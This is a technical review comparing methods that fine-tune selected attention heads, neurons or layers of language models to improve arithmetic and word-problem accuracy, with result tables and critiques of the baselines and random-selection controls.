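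Full fine-tuning did better than head training on AddSub, by 3.1 points in the 7B model and 1.1 in the 13B model. Head training had its greatest advantage on SVAMP, where the wording varies more. This is a little surprising, because Zhang and colleagues identified the heads using plain sums, and AddSub is the closest of the four datasets to plain sums.

Precise SFT also trained faster than full fine-tuning. The 7B model processed 50 examples per second instead of 15, and the 13B model processed 34 instead of 8. The speed-up is only three- to fourfold, although Precise SFT trains fewer parameters by a factor of 100 or more, because every step still runs the whole model forward and backpropagates the gradient to the lowest trained head.

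The advantage of Precise SFT in this comparison depends on how well Zhang and colleagues carried out full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change everything that Precise SFT changes, so a lower score on the training task suggests unsuitable settings or overfitting rather than a limit of the method. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for both, but a learning rate that suits 67 million parameters may be too high for 7 billion. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained subsets of heads in newer models and used a learning rate a third as large for full fine-tuning because it updates many more parameters. If Zhang and colleagues had tuned the learning rate separately for each method, full fine-tuning might have lost less on MMLU and gained more on GSM8K.

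The differences are also small for tests of this size. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the 7B model's 2.8-point gap is about 37 problems. Zhang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The 5-point losses on MMLU and CSQA appear in both models and are harder to attribute to chance.

### How many heads, and whether to add MLPs

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of trained components in LLaMA2-7B. The table also includes the untrained model and full fine-tuning for comparison.

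| Trained components | Parameters (millions) | Examples per second | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| Top 8 heads | 17 | 58 | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| Top 16 heads | 33 | 52 | 26.5 | 45.8 |
| Top 32 heads | 67 | 50 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| Top 48 heads | 101 | 46 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| Top 64 heads | 134 | 40 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| Top 32 heads + 1 MLP | 202 | 44 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Top 32 heads + 2 MLPs | 338 | 38 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
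| Top 32 heads + 3 MLPs | 473 | 31 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| Top 32 heads + 6 MLPs | 879 | 26 | 28.2 | 44.9 |
| Top 32 heads + all 32 MLPs | 4,396 | 19 | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| Everything | about 7,000 | 15 | 24.6 | 40.5 |

Training only eight heads raised GSM8K accuracy by 10.8 points, more than full fine-tuning did. Training 32 heads raised it by 12.8 points, and training 64 brought no further gain. LLaMA2-7B has at most 51 key heads, so the set of 64 includes heads below the 5% threshold.

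This pattern is consistent with a few heads doing most of the arithmetic, but also with almost any small set of heads being enough to learn the training problems. Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of disabling key heads and random heads, but did not make the same comparison for training.

MMLU scores have no simple relationship to the number of trained heads. The score was 1.3 points lower after training eight heads than after training 32, although training fewer heads should disturb the model less. The difference may be noise, or it may come from the gradient rescaling, which multiplies each selected head's gradient by a larger factor when fewer heads in its layer are selected.

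Adding MLPs had a much clearer effect, with each addition raising the GSM8K score slightly and lowering the MMLU score. Training all 32 MLPs along with the 32 heads gave the best GSM8K score in the table, 29.2%. Compared with training the heads alone, this scored 1.8 points higher on GSM8K and 2.5 points lower on MMLU, and required training 65 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect of adding MLPs as a gain of 2.1% in mathematics and a loss of 1.5% in general ability, but no row of their results matches both figures.

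Training the MLPs helped less than one might expect, given that they turn the operands into an answer. LLaMA2-7B's neurons may already calculate well enough for most GSM8K problems, and the model may fail because it misreads the problem or plans the solution badly. Training the heads could also correct some MLP errors by changing the neurons' inputs. GSM8K scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

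The run with all the MLPs gives further reason to doubt the full fine-tuning run. It trained about two thirds of the model and still scored 4.6 points higher on GSM8K and 3.4 points higher on MMLU than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also trained the rest of the model, mainly the other 992 heads and the token vectors. Freezing those may have protected the model, or the settings may have been poorly suited to full fine-tuning. Repeating full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate would help to decide between these explanations.

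### Better at word problems, or better at sums?

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same four collections of word problems. To solve "Mary has 42 apples and buys 34 more", a model has to identify the operation as addition, pick out the two numbers, add them and give the answer in the expected form. Fine-tuning could raise the final score by improving any of these steps.

Their own experiments show that GSM8K depends on more than calculation. Four of the ten strongest heads for GSM8K are not among the ten strongest for the generated sums, and these four attend mainly to words, such as "GB" in a problem about a USB drive. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 26% on GSM8K but by only 2% on the generated sums. Disabling the other six, which rank in the top ten for both, lowered accuracy by more than 50% on both.

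The simplest way to isolate calculation would be to test the model on plain sums such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" before and after training. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of such prompts from their search for key heads, but they report no accuracy on them after Precise SFT. A second way is to score only the calculations inside a longer solution. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) scores the calculations annotated in GSM8K's solutions while keeping all the other reasoning steps correct. Models that had first trained on an arithmetic dataset did 11.7% better on these calculations, on average, than models trained directly on GSM8K.

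Zhang and colleagues also did not repeat path patching or study attention patterns after training, so their scores cannot show whether head 12.22 began to copy operands more reliably, copy something else, or matter less. Even the frozen heads may have changed roles, since any head above a trained one receives altered vectors. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), heads that were negligible in the base model became critical after training on mathematics alone. That training could update every head, so the results may not carry over to Precise SFT, but they are a good reason to repeat the search for important heads.

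### The same recipe on newer models

Direct repetitions of Precise SFT on sums in newer models are hard to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) studies the heads behind step-by-step solutions to word problems. In August 2026, it still listed training only those heads as future work. The closest repetition uses a task without arithmetic.

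In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of someone turning left or right in a room and seeing an object after each turn, then asked them to name the object in view after the last turn. Like Zhang and colleagues, they ranked heads by path patching and trained the query, key, value and output matrices of the top 32. Their corrupted prompts reversed the final turn, and they scored each head by the difference between two answers' logits instead of by a single logit.

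In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, head training raised accuracy on this task from 48.7% to 78.7%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 96.3%. In the 3B model, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 80.1% with head training and to 88.5% with full fine-tuning. Head training largely preserved general ability, as it had in LLaMA 2. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the 7B model scored 49.2% before training, 48.4% after head training and 35.8% after full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' results therefore confirm that training 32 heads does little damage to general ability, but not that it matches full fine-tuning on arithmetic. Their task has a single fixed format and may benefit more from large changes to the model than mixed word problems do.

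The best recent evidence for mathematics comes from Shi and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In this method, the model writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. They ranked heads by the size of the loss gradient for each head's parameters, not by path patching, and trained half of all heads. That half contains 10 to 12% of each model's parameters, a far larger share than in Precise SFT. They trained on 1,000 competition-style problems and tested on 1,000 others from the same source and 500 from MATH, a separate collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

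| Trained part | 1.7B, same source | 1.7B, MATH | 4B, same source | 4B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 70.2 | 42.4 | 81.4 |
| Top half of heads | 36.7 | 76.7 | 56.9 | 86.6 |
| Random half of heads | **38.6** | **79.2** | 53.3 | 83.6 |
| Bottom half of heads | 30.9 | 73.6 | 50.8 | 84.1 |
| All heads | 33.1 | 74.2 | 55.3 | 86.0 |
| Everything | 35.3 | 73.6 | **58.2** | **88.2** |

Training half of the heads came close to full fine-tuning or exceeded it, which supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that a model can improve at mathematics while most of its parameters stay frozen. The evidence that careful selection of heads helps is weaker. The top half beat the bottom half in every column, but in the smaller model a random half did better than both. The scores for the top and bottom halves are averages over three runs with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, and no spread is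 given for the random half, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between the top and random halves is weak evidence of a real difference. Shi and colleagues also caution that they tested only small models without long reasoning traces. Like Zhang and colleagues, they scored whole solutions rather than individual sums.

### Training heads and single neurons

Training a whole MLP as well adds 135 million parameters, most of them in neurons that probably have little to do with the task. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) selected single neurons along with parts of attention heads. They used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark made by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers.

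They first looked for the point at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they sampled one correct and one incorrect solution from the model. They gave the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution and had it complete each one, always picking the most probable next token. The decisive step is the token that switches the final answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one example, the solution stays correct if the word after "6 girls were absent, but" is "the", and goes wrong if it is "no".

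To find the components that favour the correct token, they gave every neuron, and the query, key and value parts of every head, a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. The component's output h becomes

mᵢ · 2h + (1 − mᵢ) · h

so a value of 1 doubles the output and a value of 0 leaves it alone. They trained the mask values, with the model itself frozen, to minimise

−(logit of the desired token − logit of the undesired token) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

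The first term favors components whose doubling raises the correct token's logit relative to the other token's. The second penalizes each component selected, so a larger λ gives a shorter list. Prakash and colleagues then updated only the listed components, in 50 training steps that widened the gap between the two logits.

In the two Gemma-2 models, as in Llama 3, several heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the mask has fewer entries for keys than for queries. This complicates Precise SFT, because training one head's key matrix also changes the other heads that share it.

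Prakash and colleagues also ran the same training without the mask, so that every component could change, and compared both versions with LoRA. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic in percent.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Before | Listed components only | Any component | LoRA | Share of components listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | **57.9** | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | **88.1** | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
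| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | **80.6** | 74.6 | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | **79.7** | 0.44% |

The last column counts components, not parameters. A single neuron counts as much as a head's whole query matrix, so these shares are not comparable with the 1% of parameters in Precise SFT.

Updating fewer than 2% of components brought gains of 4.4 to 11.4 points. Some of this may come from familiarity with the templates, since the training and test problems use the same 100 templates with different names and numbers. Prakash and colleagues found that most errors in the models' wrong solutions came from faulty reasoning steps and few from miscalculation, so the gains are not evidence of better arithmetic.

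Letting any component change gave almost the same accuracy as updating only the listed ones, with a difference of at most 1.2 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Both versions also stayed within about 2 points of the original models on tests of general knowledge. The choice of training tokens mattered more. When Prakash and colleagues trained on the first token where the two solutions differ, which is often harmless, the gains from the listed components were smaller in all four models, falling from 11.4 points to 2.9 in Gemma-2-2B.

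## Other ways to choose which parameters to train

Precise SFT searches the pretrained model for the parts to train, so it may miss parts that training needs to change. Later methods avoid this problem by training the model once to see what changes, predicting the change from a very short training run, or looking for components that could have prevented the model's mistakes. Attention Head Reweighting skips selection and trains one scaling factor per head.

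### CircuitLoRA: train once to find the layers

Ordinary LoRA gives the matrices it adds the same rank in every layer. The rank is the inner dimension of A and B, and a higher rank allows a more complex change but adds more parameters. Wang and colleagues developed CircuitLoRA, which gives a higher rank to the layers where an earlier fine-tuning run changed the arithmetic circuit most. It works as follows:

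1. Find the pretrained model's circuit for the task with EAP-IG.
2. Fine-tune the model on the task and find the circuit again.
3. Compute how much each edge changed, and combine the changes into one score per layer.
4. Pick the five layers with the highest scores.
5. Go back to the pretrained model, add LoRA matrices of rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others, and train them.

The published algorithm leaves open whether an edge from layer 8 to layer 12 counts towards layer 8, layer 12 or both.

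The test model, Pythia-1.4B, has 24 layers, so the average rank is (5 × 32 + 19 × 8) / 24 = 13. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on additions and subtractions with numbers up to a given limit.

| Method | Parameters trained | Up to 100 | Up to 200 | Up to 300 | Up to 400 | Up to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 46.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.44% | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 64.3 |
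| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 96.7 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 68.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | **97.4** | 90.3 | 80.5 | **78.2** | 69.7 |
| CircuitLoRA, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72% | 96.9 | 90.4 | **82.7** | 77.9 | **70.6** |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 96.8 | **90.5** | 79.2 | 75.3 | 63.6 |

CircuitLoRA scores about as well as rank-32 LoRA while training about two fifths as many parameters. Its clearest lead is on numbers up to 300, where it scores 82.7% and rank-32 LoRA scores 80.5%, a difference of 22 problems on a 1,000-problem test set. Each score is an average of five runs, but Wang and colleagues do not give the spread between runs. The two methods are within a percentage point of each other on multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. CircuitLoRA's largest gain over rank-16 LoRA, which trains slightly more parameters, is on number sequences, where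 it scores 92.2% and rank-16 LoRA scores 83.4%.

Some of these gains may come from larger training steps rather than from the rank. On sums, the five chosen layers trained with a learning rate of 0.0004 or 0.0005, while the other layers and ordinary LoRA mostly used 0.0003. On sequences, the chosen layers had twice the learning rate of the rest. CircuitLoRA also has a slight advantage in principle because its circuits were found on the test problems, although a choice of five layers out of 24 can carry very little information about individual test problems.

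Wang and colleagues also list a larger version, with rank 64 in the chosen layers and rank 32 elsewhere, that scored 83.1% on numbers up to 300. They state that it trains 1.42% of the parameters, which is impossible with these ranks, since rank 32 in every layer already takes 1.75%. A share of 1.42% fits rank 16 outside the chosen layers, so the stated rank of 32 is probably a mistake.

The main drawback of CircuitLoRA is that it needs a fine-tuned model before it can identify which layers to favour. For numbers up to 500, an ordinary rank-32 run gives 69.7%. CircuitLoRA adds two circuit searches and a second training run, and reaches 70.6%. Its smaller parameter count is useful to someone who has to store many adapted versions of one model, but the whole procedure takes more computation than the ordinary run.

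Reusing circuits from simpler tasks could make the first run unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested this on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the pretrained model solved 0.9%. They merged the addition and subtraction circuit with the multiplication and division circuit, and used the merged circuit to pick the five layers. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when they used the two-step task's own circuit and 64.7% for rank-32 LoRA.

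The merged circuit shared 69 of its 100 strongest edges with the two-step circuit. However, the addition and subtraction circuit shares 51 of its 100 strongest edges with the multiplication and division circuit. Many of the 69 may therefore be edges that the model uses for any short calculation.

### Predicting the later circuit from a short run

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes choosing which parameters to train as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the choice comes before training but the circuit that will use those parameters may only exist afterwards. If the pretrained model cannot do the task at all, a search for the circuit will find nothing. Freezing every parameter that scores low in the search may then freeze the ones the model needs to learn the task.

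Their method estimates how important each part of the model will be after training, using a very small amount of training:

1. Train a copy of the model on 1% of the training data, for one epoch and at 1% of the normal learning rate.
2. Subtract the original parameters from the new ones. The difference, Δθ, is the direction in which training begins to move the model.
3. Score each part of the original model by attribution patching, with the same single-slope estimate as for edges.
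4. Estimate how this score would change if the parameters moved K times as far in the same direction.
5. Repeat the estimate for ten values of K, average the results and rank the parts.

The formula for step 4 is

E(after) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where θ stands for the original parameters, E is the attribution score, and S is the gradient of E, or how fast the score changes as the parameters change. The formula averages the rate of change at the start and at the end of the move, then multiplies this average by the distance.

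Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model has one parameter and training moves it by 0.5. Head A has a score of 1, which changes at a rate of 20 at the start of the move and 10 at the end, so its predicted score is 1 + ½ (20 + 10) × 0.5 = 8.5. Head B's score is 5 and does not change, so its predicted score is also 5. A search of the pretrained model would rank B above A, but A's predicted score is higher.

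Because S is the slope of E, the formula approximates the score in a model whose parameters have moved K times as far as in the short run. It assumes that training continues in a straight line. Real training changes direction as the model learns, so the prediction should be least reliable when the parameters have to move a long way. Computing S exactly would require second derivatives, which need a lot of computation in a large model. Chen and colleagues replace that part of the calculation with the difference between the gradients of the original and the briefly trained model.

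Chen and colleagues compared their predicted ranking of components with the ranking in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B, using a sentence-completion task with people's names. Surprisingly, the predicted and actual top 50 overlapped more when the short run used 1% of the data than when it used 10% or 20%. They argue that a small step gives a cleaner direction and leaves more room to vary K. Runs on one or two examples gave unstable rankings, probably because so few examples do not represent the task.

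Chen and colleagues use the ranking in two ways. The fine-grained version updates the top 20% of single parameters, which they call neurons. In Mistral-7B that is 1.4 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as Precise SFT trains in LLaMA2-7B. The coarser version ranks whole weight matrices and gives each a LoRA rank between 1 and 32, averaging 8.

The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy in percent on arithmetic questions, averaged over numbers with two to five digits.

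| Basis for the choice | Top 20% of parameters | LoRA with varying ranks |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| Scores in the original model | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| Scores after the short run | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Predicted scores | **98.8** | **100.0** |

Most of the improvement comes from the short run. Ranking the parameters after it, with no extrapolation, raised accuracy from 55.8% to 87.2% in the fine-grained version and from 83.5% to 99.6% in the LoRA version. The extrapolation mattered more on harder problems. Chen and colleagues varied the numbers from two to seven digits and the problems from one to six operations. As difficulty rose, accuracy fell steeply with both simpler rankings but stayed high with the predicted one. They attribute this to harder tasks moving the parameters further, which makes a ranking from near the start less accurate.

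On five- and six-step problems, the method also outperformed the others in the larger LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B. The time needed to locate the parameters grows faster than model size, but the total time was still among the lowest of the methods compared.

These results are weaker evidence about arithmetic than they seem, because the model chooses among lettered options instead of writing out a sum, and most of the wrong options are easy to rule out. In one training question, the problem is 80 plus 29 and the options are two strings of meaningless characters, 378, 54942, 388, 109 and 4. No other option is close to the correct answer, 109, so the model needs only a rough estimate to choose it. A few heuristic neurons that respond to ranges of results could be enough. The published three- and seven-digit examples have the same weakness, so questions with more digits are not necessarily harder.

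The run without any selection is also suspicious, because full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples per task scored 15.7%, barely above the 14% or so expected from guessing among seven options. The task is easy, so the training settings were probably unsuitable. The 71.8% in the other column probably comes from LoRA with the same rank everywhere, although Chen and colleagues describe both baselines as full fine-tuning. They also give two scores, exactly ten points apart, for what appears to be the same run on a set of language tasks, so at least one of their tables contains an error.

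CircuitLoRA, one of the comparison methods, reached 98.6% on the arithmetic questions, against 98.8% and 100% for the two versions of the new method. On a broad set of general tests, it scored 59.7%, against 60.1% and 61.5%. CircuitLoRA was so close to the maximum on arithmetic that these questions left little room to show an advantage for prediction. The practical advantage of prediction is that it needs only the short run beforehand, while CircuitLoRA needs a complete one.

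### Choosing by the model's own mistakes

Constructive Circuit Amplification, which Prakash and colleagues used to select heads and single neurons together, also chooses components before training, but its criterion is whether they favour the better token at the decisive step of a solution.

The method needs a program that can check answers, and it needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For each model, Prakash and colleagues kept only the GSM-Symbolic templates on which its accuracy was below 80%. For Gemma-2-9B this left 26 templates with 26 training problems each, or 676 problems, and they obtained both a correct and an incorrect solution for 512 of them. The method can therefore make an existing ability more reliable, but when the ability is missing there are few correct solutions to compare. Pythia-1.4B, which solved 0.9% of the two-step problems above, would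 provide very few.

Most of the computation comes before the update. If the decisive token is the sixtieth, finding it takes 60 completions for one problem. Training the mask then takes up to 50 passes through the data for each of four candidate values of the penalty λ. The update is short, but Prakash and colleagues repeat it with seven learning rates and compare the results on 400 validation problems.

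The update can change much of the attention even though the mask selects only a small share of components. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with eight heads each, the mask selected an average of 180 of the 208 query matrices, along with 75 of 104 key matrices and 61 of 104 value matrices. The selected matrices hold about 186 million parameters, or 7% of the model, not counting the roughly 4,000 selected neurons. In OLMo-2-13B, the mask selected 767 of 1,600 query matrices but only 13 key matrices.

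The selection also varies from run to run. In Gemma-2-9B, the mask selected 649 neurons on average over three runs, with a spread of 449. The runs still gave similar accuracy, which suggests that many different sets of neurons work equally well.

The next table shows the change in score, in points, with Constructive Circuit Amplification before the slash and LoRA after it. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

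| Model | GSM-Symbolic | MMLU humanities | MMLU science and mathematics | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +11.4 / +16.8 | 0.0 / −1.0 | +0.3 / +0.5 | +1.3 / +0.5 | +0.1 / −2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.4 / +4.3 | +0.2 / +0.3 | +0.8 / +0.5 | +2.0 / +1.9 | −0.3 / −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +5.5 / +0.7 | −0.1 / −0.1 | −0.1 / −0.3 | −0.1 / +0.4 | +0.1 / −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | +4.4 / +5.5 | +0.1 / +0.4 | +0.1 / +0.2 | −0.6 / +1.7 | −0.3 / +0.1 |

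Constructive Circuit Amplification did almost no damage to general knowledge, but LoRA did almost none either, apart from a loss of 2 points on TruthfulQA in the smallest model. These tests give little reason to prefer one method over the other. The mask made a clear difference in one case. When Prakash and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on the first differing token, its TriviaQA score fell by 4 points if every component could change, but by only 0.4 with the mask.

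The comparison on GSM-Symbolic is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in their training data as well as in what they update. LoRA trained on the problems in the ordinary way, while Constructive Circuit Amplification trained on single decisive tokens from the model's own attempts. LoRA was also very sensitive to its settings. The table shows LoRA at whichever of eight learning rates gave the best test accuracy, which favours LoRA. At the highest rate, its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.1% in Gemma-2-9B and from 73.9% to 44.2% in OLMo-2-7B. A possible reason is that the reference solutions moved these instruction-tuned models away from a way of reasoning that already worked better for them. If so, the gains of Constructive Circuit Amplification in these two models come more from its choice of training tokens than from its choice of components.

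### Scaling heads instead of rewriting them

All the methods so far change the weights inside the chosen components or add new weights to them. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, leave every head as it is and change only how strongly it contributes. With reweighting, the attention part of a layer computes

z + Σₕ (1 + βₕ) h(z)

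where z is the residual stream, h(z) is a head's output and βₕ is a single trainable number for each head. It starts at 0, which leaves the model unchanged. A value of 1 doubles the head's contribution, and −1 removes it. Training adjusts only these numbers, with a penalty that keeps them small. Afterwards, the factors can be multiplied into the heads' output matrices, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

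This method needs no search beforehand and trains only 1,152 factors in Qwen3-8B, compared with 479,232 parameters for LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible. In LLaMA2-7B it would train 1,024, compared with the 67 million parameters that Precise SFT trains.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested head reweighting on six text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a web address belongs to a phishing site, but not on mathematics. They used four models with up to 8 billion parameters. With ten training examples, head reweighting reached an average accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 68.3% for LoRA and 71.2% for the best alternative. With 100 examples, LoRA was slightly ahead, at 83.1% against 82.7%, and they recommend other methods from about 300 examples onwards. Arithmetic training sets are much larger, since a program can generate any number of sums, so the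 main advantage of head reweighting, that it rarely overfits, would matter less.

Scaling heads might also be too limited for sums. Oikarinen and colleagues expect it to work less well on tasks that need precise control over the output, especially when no head already does something relevant. If a model gets 42 + 34 wrong because the head that brings 34 to the last token contributes too weakly, a larger factor for that head could correct the error. If the head copies the wrong number, or the error arises in the MLPs that combine the numbers, scaling heads can help only indirectly, by changing what later components receive.

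The trained factors could still help find the heads that matter for arithmetic. Oikarinen and colleagues used a penalty that pushes most factors to exactly zero, and found that rescaling one of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B improved phishing detection by about 2 points, while rescaling five improved it by about 4. Head 11 in layer 14 received a large factor only on this task, and at the end of the prompt it attended only to the word "Phishing". Two heads in layer 15 received large factors on all four tasks examined. Removing both lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling them raised it to 71.7%. If someone trained such factors on sums, they could easily compare the resulting list with the key heads from path patching.

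The table below sets these methods beside Precise SFT.

| Method | What it selects | When | What it updates | Tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise SFT | 32 attention heads, or these and some MLPs | Before training, by path patching | All weights of the selected components | Word problems |
| CircuitLoRA | Five layers | After a complete first training run | LoRA matrices in all layers, with a higher rank in the five | Sums and other short calculations |
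| Prediction from a short run (Chen and colleagues) | Single parameters or weight matrices | After a run on 1% of the data | The top 20% of parameters, or LoRA matrices of varying rank | Multiple-choice arithmetic, logic, language tasks |
| Constructive Circuit Amplification | Query, key and value matrices, and MLP neurons | Before training, from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions | Weights of the selected components | Word problems from templates |
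| Attention Head Reweighting | Nothing in advance | During training, through the size of the factors | One scaling factor per head | Text classification, no mathematics |

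## Testing whether the choice of components matters

When Zhang and colleagues trained the 32 strongest heads of LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.6% to 27.4%. Path patching may have found the right heads, or any 32 heads may have worked as well because training them changes only 1% of the model. The same uncertainty applies to every method that selects parameters before training.

The usual comparisons cannot show whether the choice of components matters. Full fine-tuning differs from head training both in which parameters it changes and in how many, so either difference could explain a gap between the two. Training more heads from the ranked list also changes both, because the added heads have lower scores. LoRA with the same number of parameters makes a different kind of update and spreads it over many layers. Training the lowest-ranked heads keeps the number fixed, but those heads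 may be unusually bad choices, for example because they push against the correct answer.

A random-selection control applies the same training to an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. Its score is what someone would get without searching for components to train. Zhang and colleagues did not train randomly chosen heads, so their results do not establish whether the choice of heads mattered.

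### Random layers for LoRA

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on sums that location matters. They compared CircuitLoRA with a control, RandomLoRA. Both use rank 32 in five layers and rank 8 in the rest, but RandomLoRA picks the five at random. Both methods train every layer, so the comparison tests where to put the extra rank, not which layers to train.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with ordinary rank-8 LoRA for reference. The last column is the learning rate in CircuitLoRA's five chosen layers. Its other layers used 0.0003.

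| Task | Rank 8 everywhere | RandomLoRA | CircuitLoRA | Learning rate in chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums up to 100 | 95.4 | 95.7 | **96.9** | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
| Sums up to 200 | 86.4 | 87.3 | **90.4** | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
| Sums up to 300 | 78.3 | 77.5 | **82.7** | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
| Sums up to 400 | 73.1 | 73.3 | **77.9** | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
| Sums up to 500 | 64.3 | 63.7 | **70.6** | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
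| Multiplication and division | 94.3 | 95.5 | **96.0** | 0.0002 |
| Number sequences | 79.6 | 81.7 | **92.2** | 0.0006 |
| Least common multiples | 91.2 | 90.4 | **92.6** | 0.0004 |
| Linear functions | 96.8 | 97.7 | **99.4** | 0.0004 |
| Two-step problems | 60.5 | 62.3 | **67.2** | not given |

CircuitLoRA beat its random control on all ten tasks, by 4.1 points on average. A larger version also beat its own random control on all nine tasks where Wang and colleagues tested both. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce wins in all nineteen comparisons.

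The learning rates might explain the gaps between CircuitLoRA and RandomLoRA, however. Wang and colleagues list special rates for CircuitLoRA's chosen layers but none for RandomLoRA's, so the random layers may have trained more slowly. The sizes of the gaps fit this explanation fairly well. The widest gap, 10.5 points, is on number sequences, where the chosen layers had twice the usual rate. The narrowest, 0.5 points, is on multiplication and division, the only task where the chosen layers had a lower rate than the rest. That task also left little room for a gap, since full fine-tuning reached only 95.8% on it.

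RandomLoRA's scores are a second reason for caution. It trains 62% more parameters than rank-8 LoRA but scored only half a point higher on average, and slightly lower on three tasks. In the larger version, on sums up to 500, it scored 64.2%, while ordinary LoRA scored 68.3% at rank 16 and 69.7% at rank 32. Extra rank in a few layers should not lower the score by 4 points or more. Differences in training settings or variation between runs can apparently change these scores by about as much as the gap the control is supposed to measure.

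The control may also cover only one random choice of layers. Each score is a mean of five runs, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they drew new layers for each run. If they drew once, an unlucky draw would hurt all five runs. There are 42,504 ways to pick five layers out of 24, and a random five shares about one layer on average with CircuitLoRA's five. A cleaner control would draw five new layers for every run and give them the same learning rate as CircuitLoRA's.

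### Random masks in the CircuitKIT audit

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against careful selection of components. It introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits and uses them to prune, compress or fine-tune a model. For fine-tuning, a selection method ranks the model's components, and training updates only the weights in the top 30%. The control updates the weights in a random 30%, with the same data and settings.

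They ran eight selection methods on each of two models. Averaged over these 16 pairs, accuracy was 0.1 points lower with the selected weights than with random ones. They published detailed scores for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They trained the model on 500 questions and tested it on 300 others. The table also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary writing. Before training, perplexity was 11.05, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

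| Selection method | Accuracy: selected 30% | Random 30% | All weights | Perplexity: selected 30% | Random 30% | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| Edge attribution patching | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

IBCircuit trains a mask over the components, and Taylor is a standard pruning score based on the gradient of the loss. IBCircuit's lead of 3 points over random selection is nine questions out of 300. On a test of that size, chance alone typically moves a score by 2 or 3 points. An average over 16 pairs varies less and would probably have shown a consistent advantage of 4 or 5 points, like CircuitLoRA's, but an advantage of 1 point could have gone unnoticed.

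Perplexity stayed fairly close to its original value with both kinds of mask and rose much more when all the weights were trained. Seth and colleagues conclude that the frozen 70% protects the model's general ability, whichever 30% they train. Training random heads might therefore have preserved LLaMA2-7B's MMLU score as well as training the key heads did in Precise SFT.

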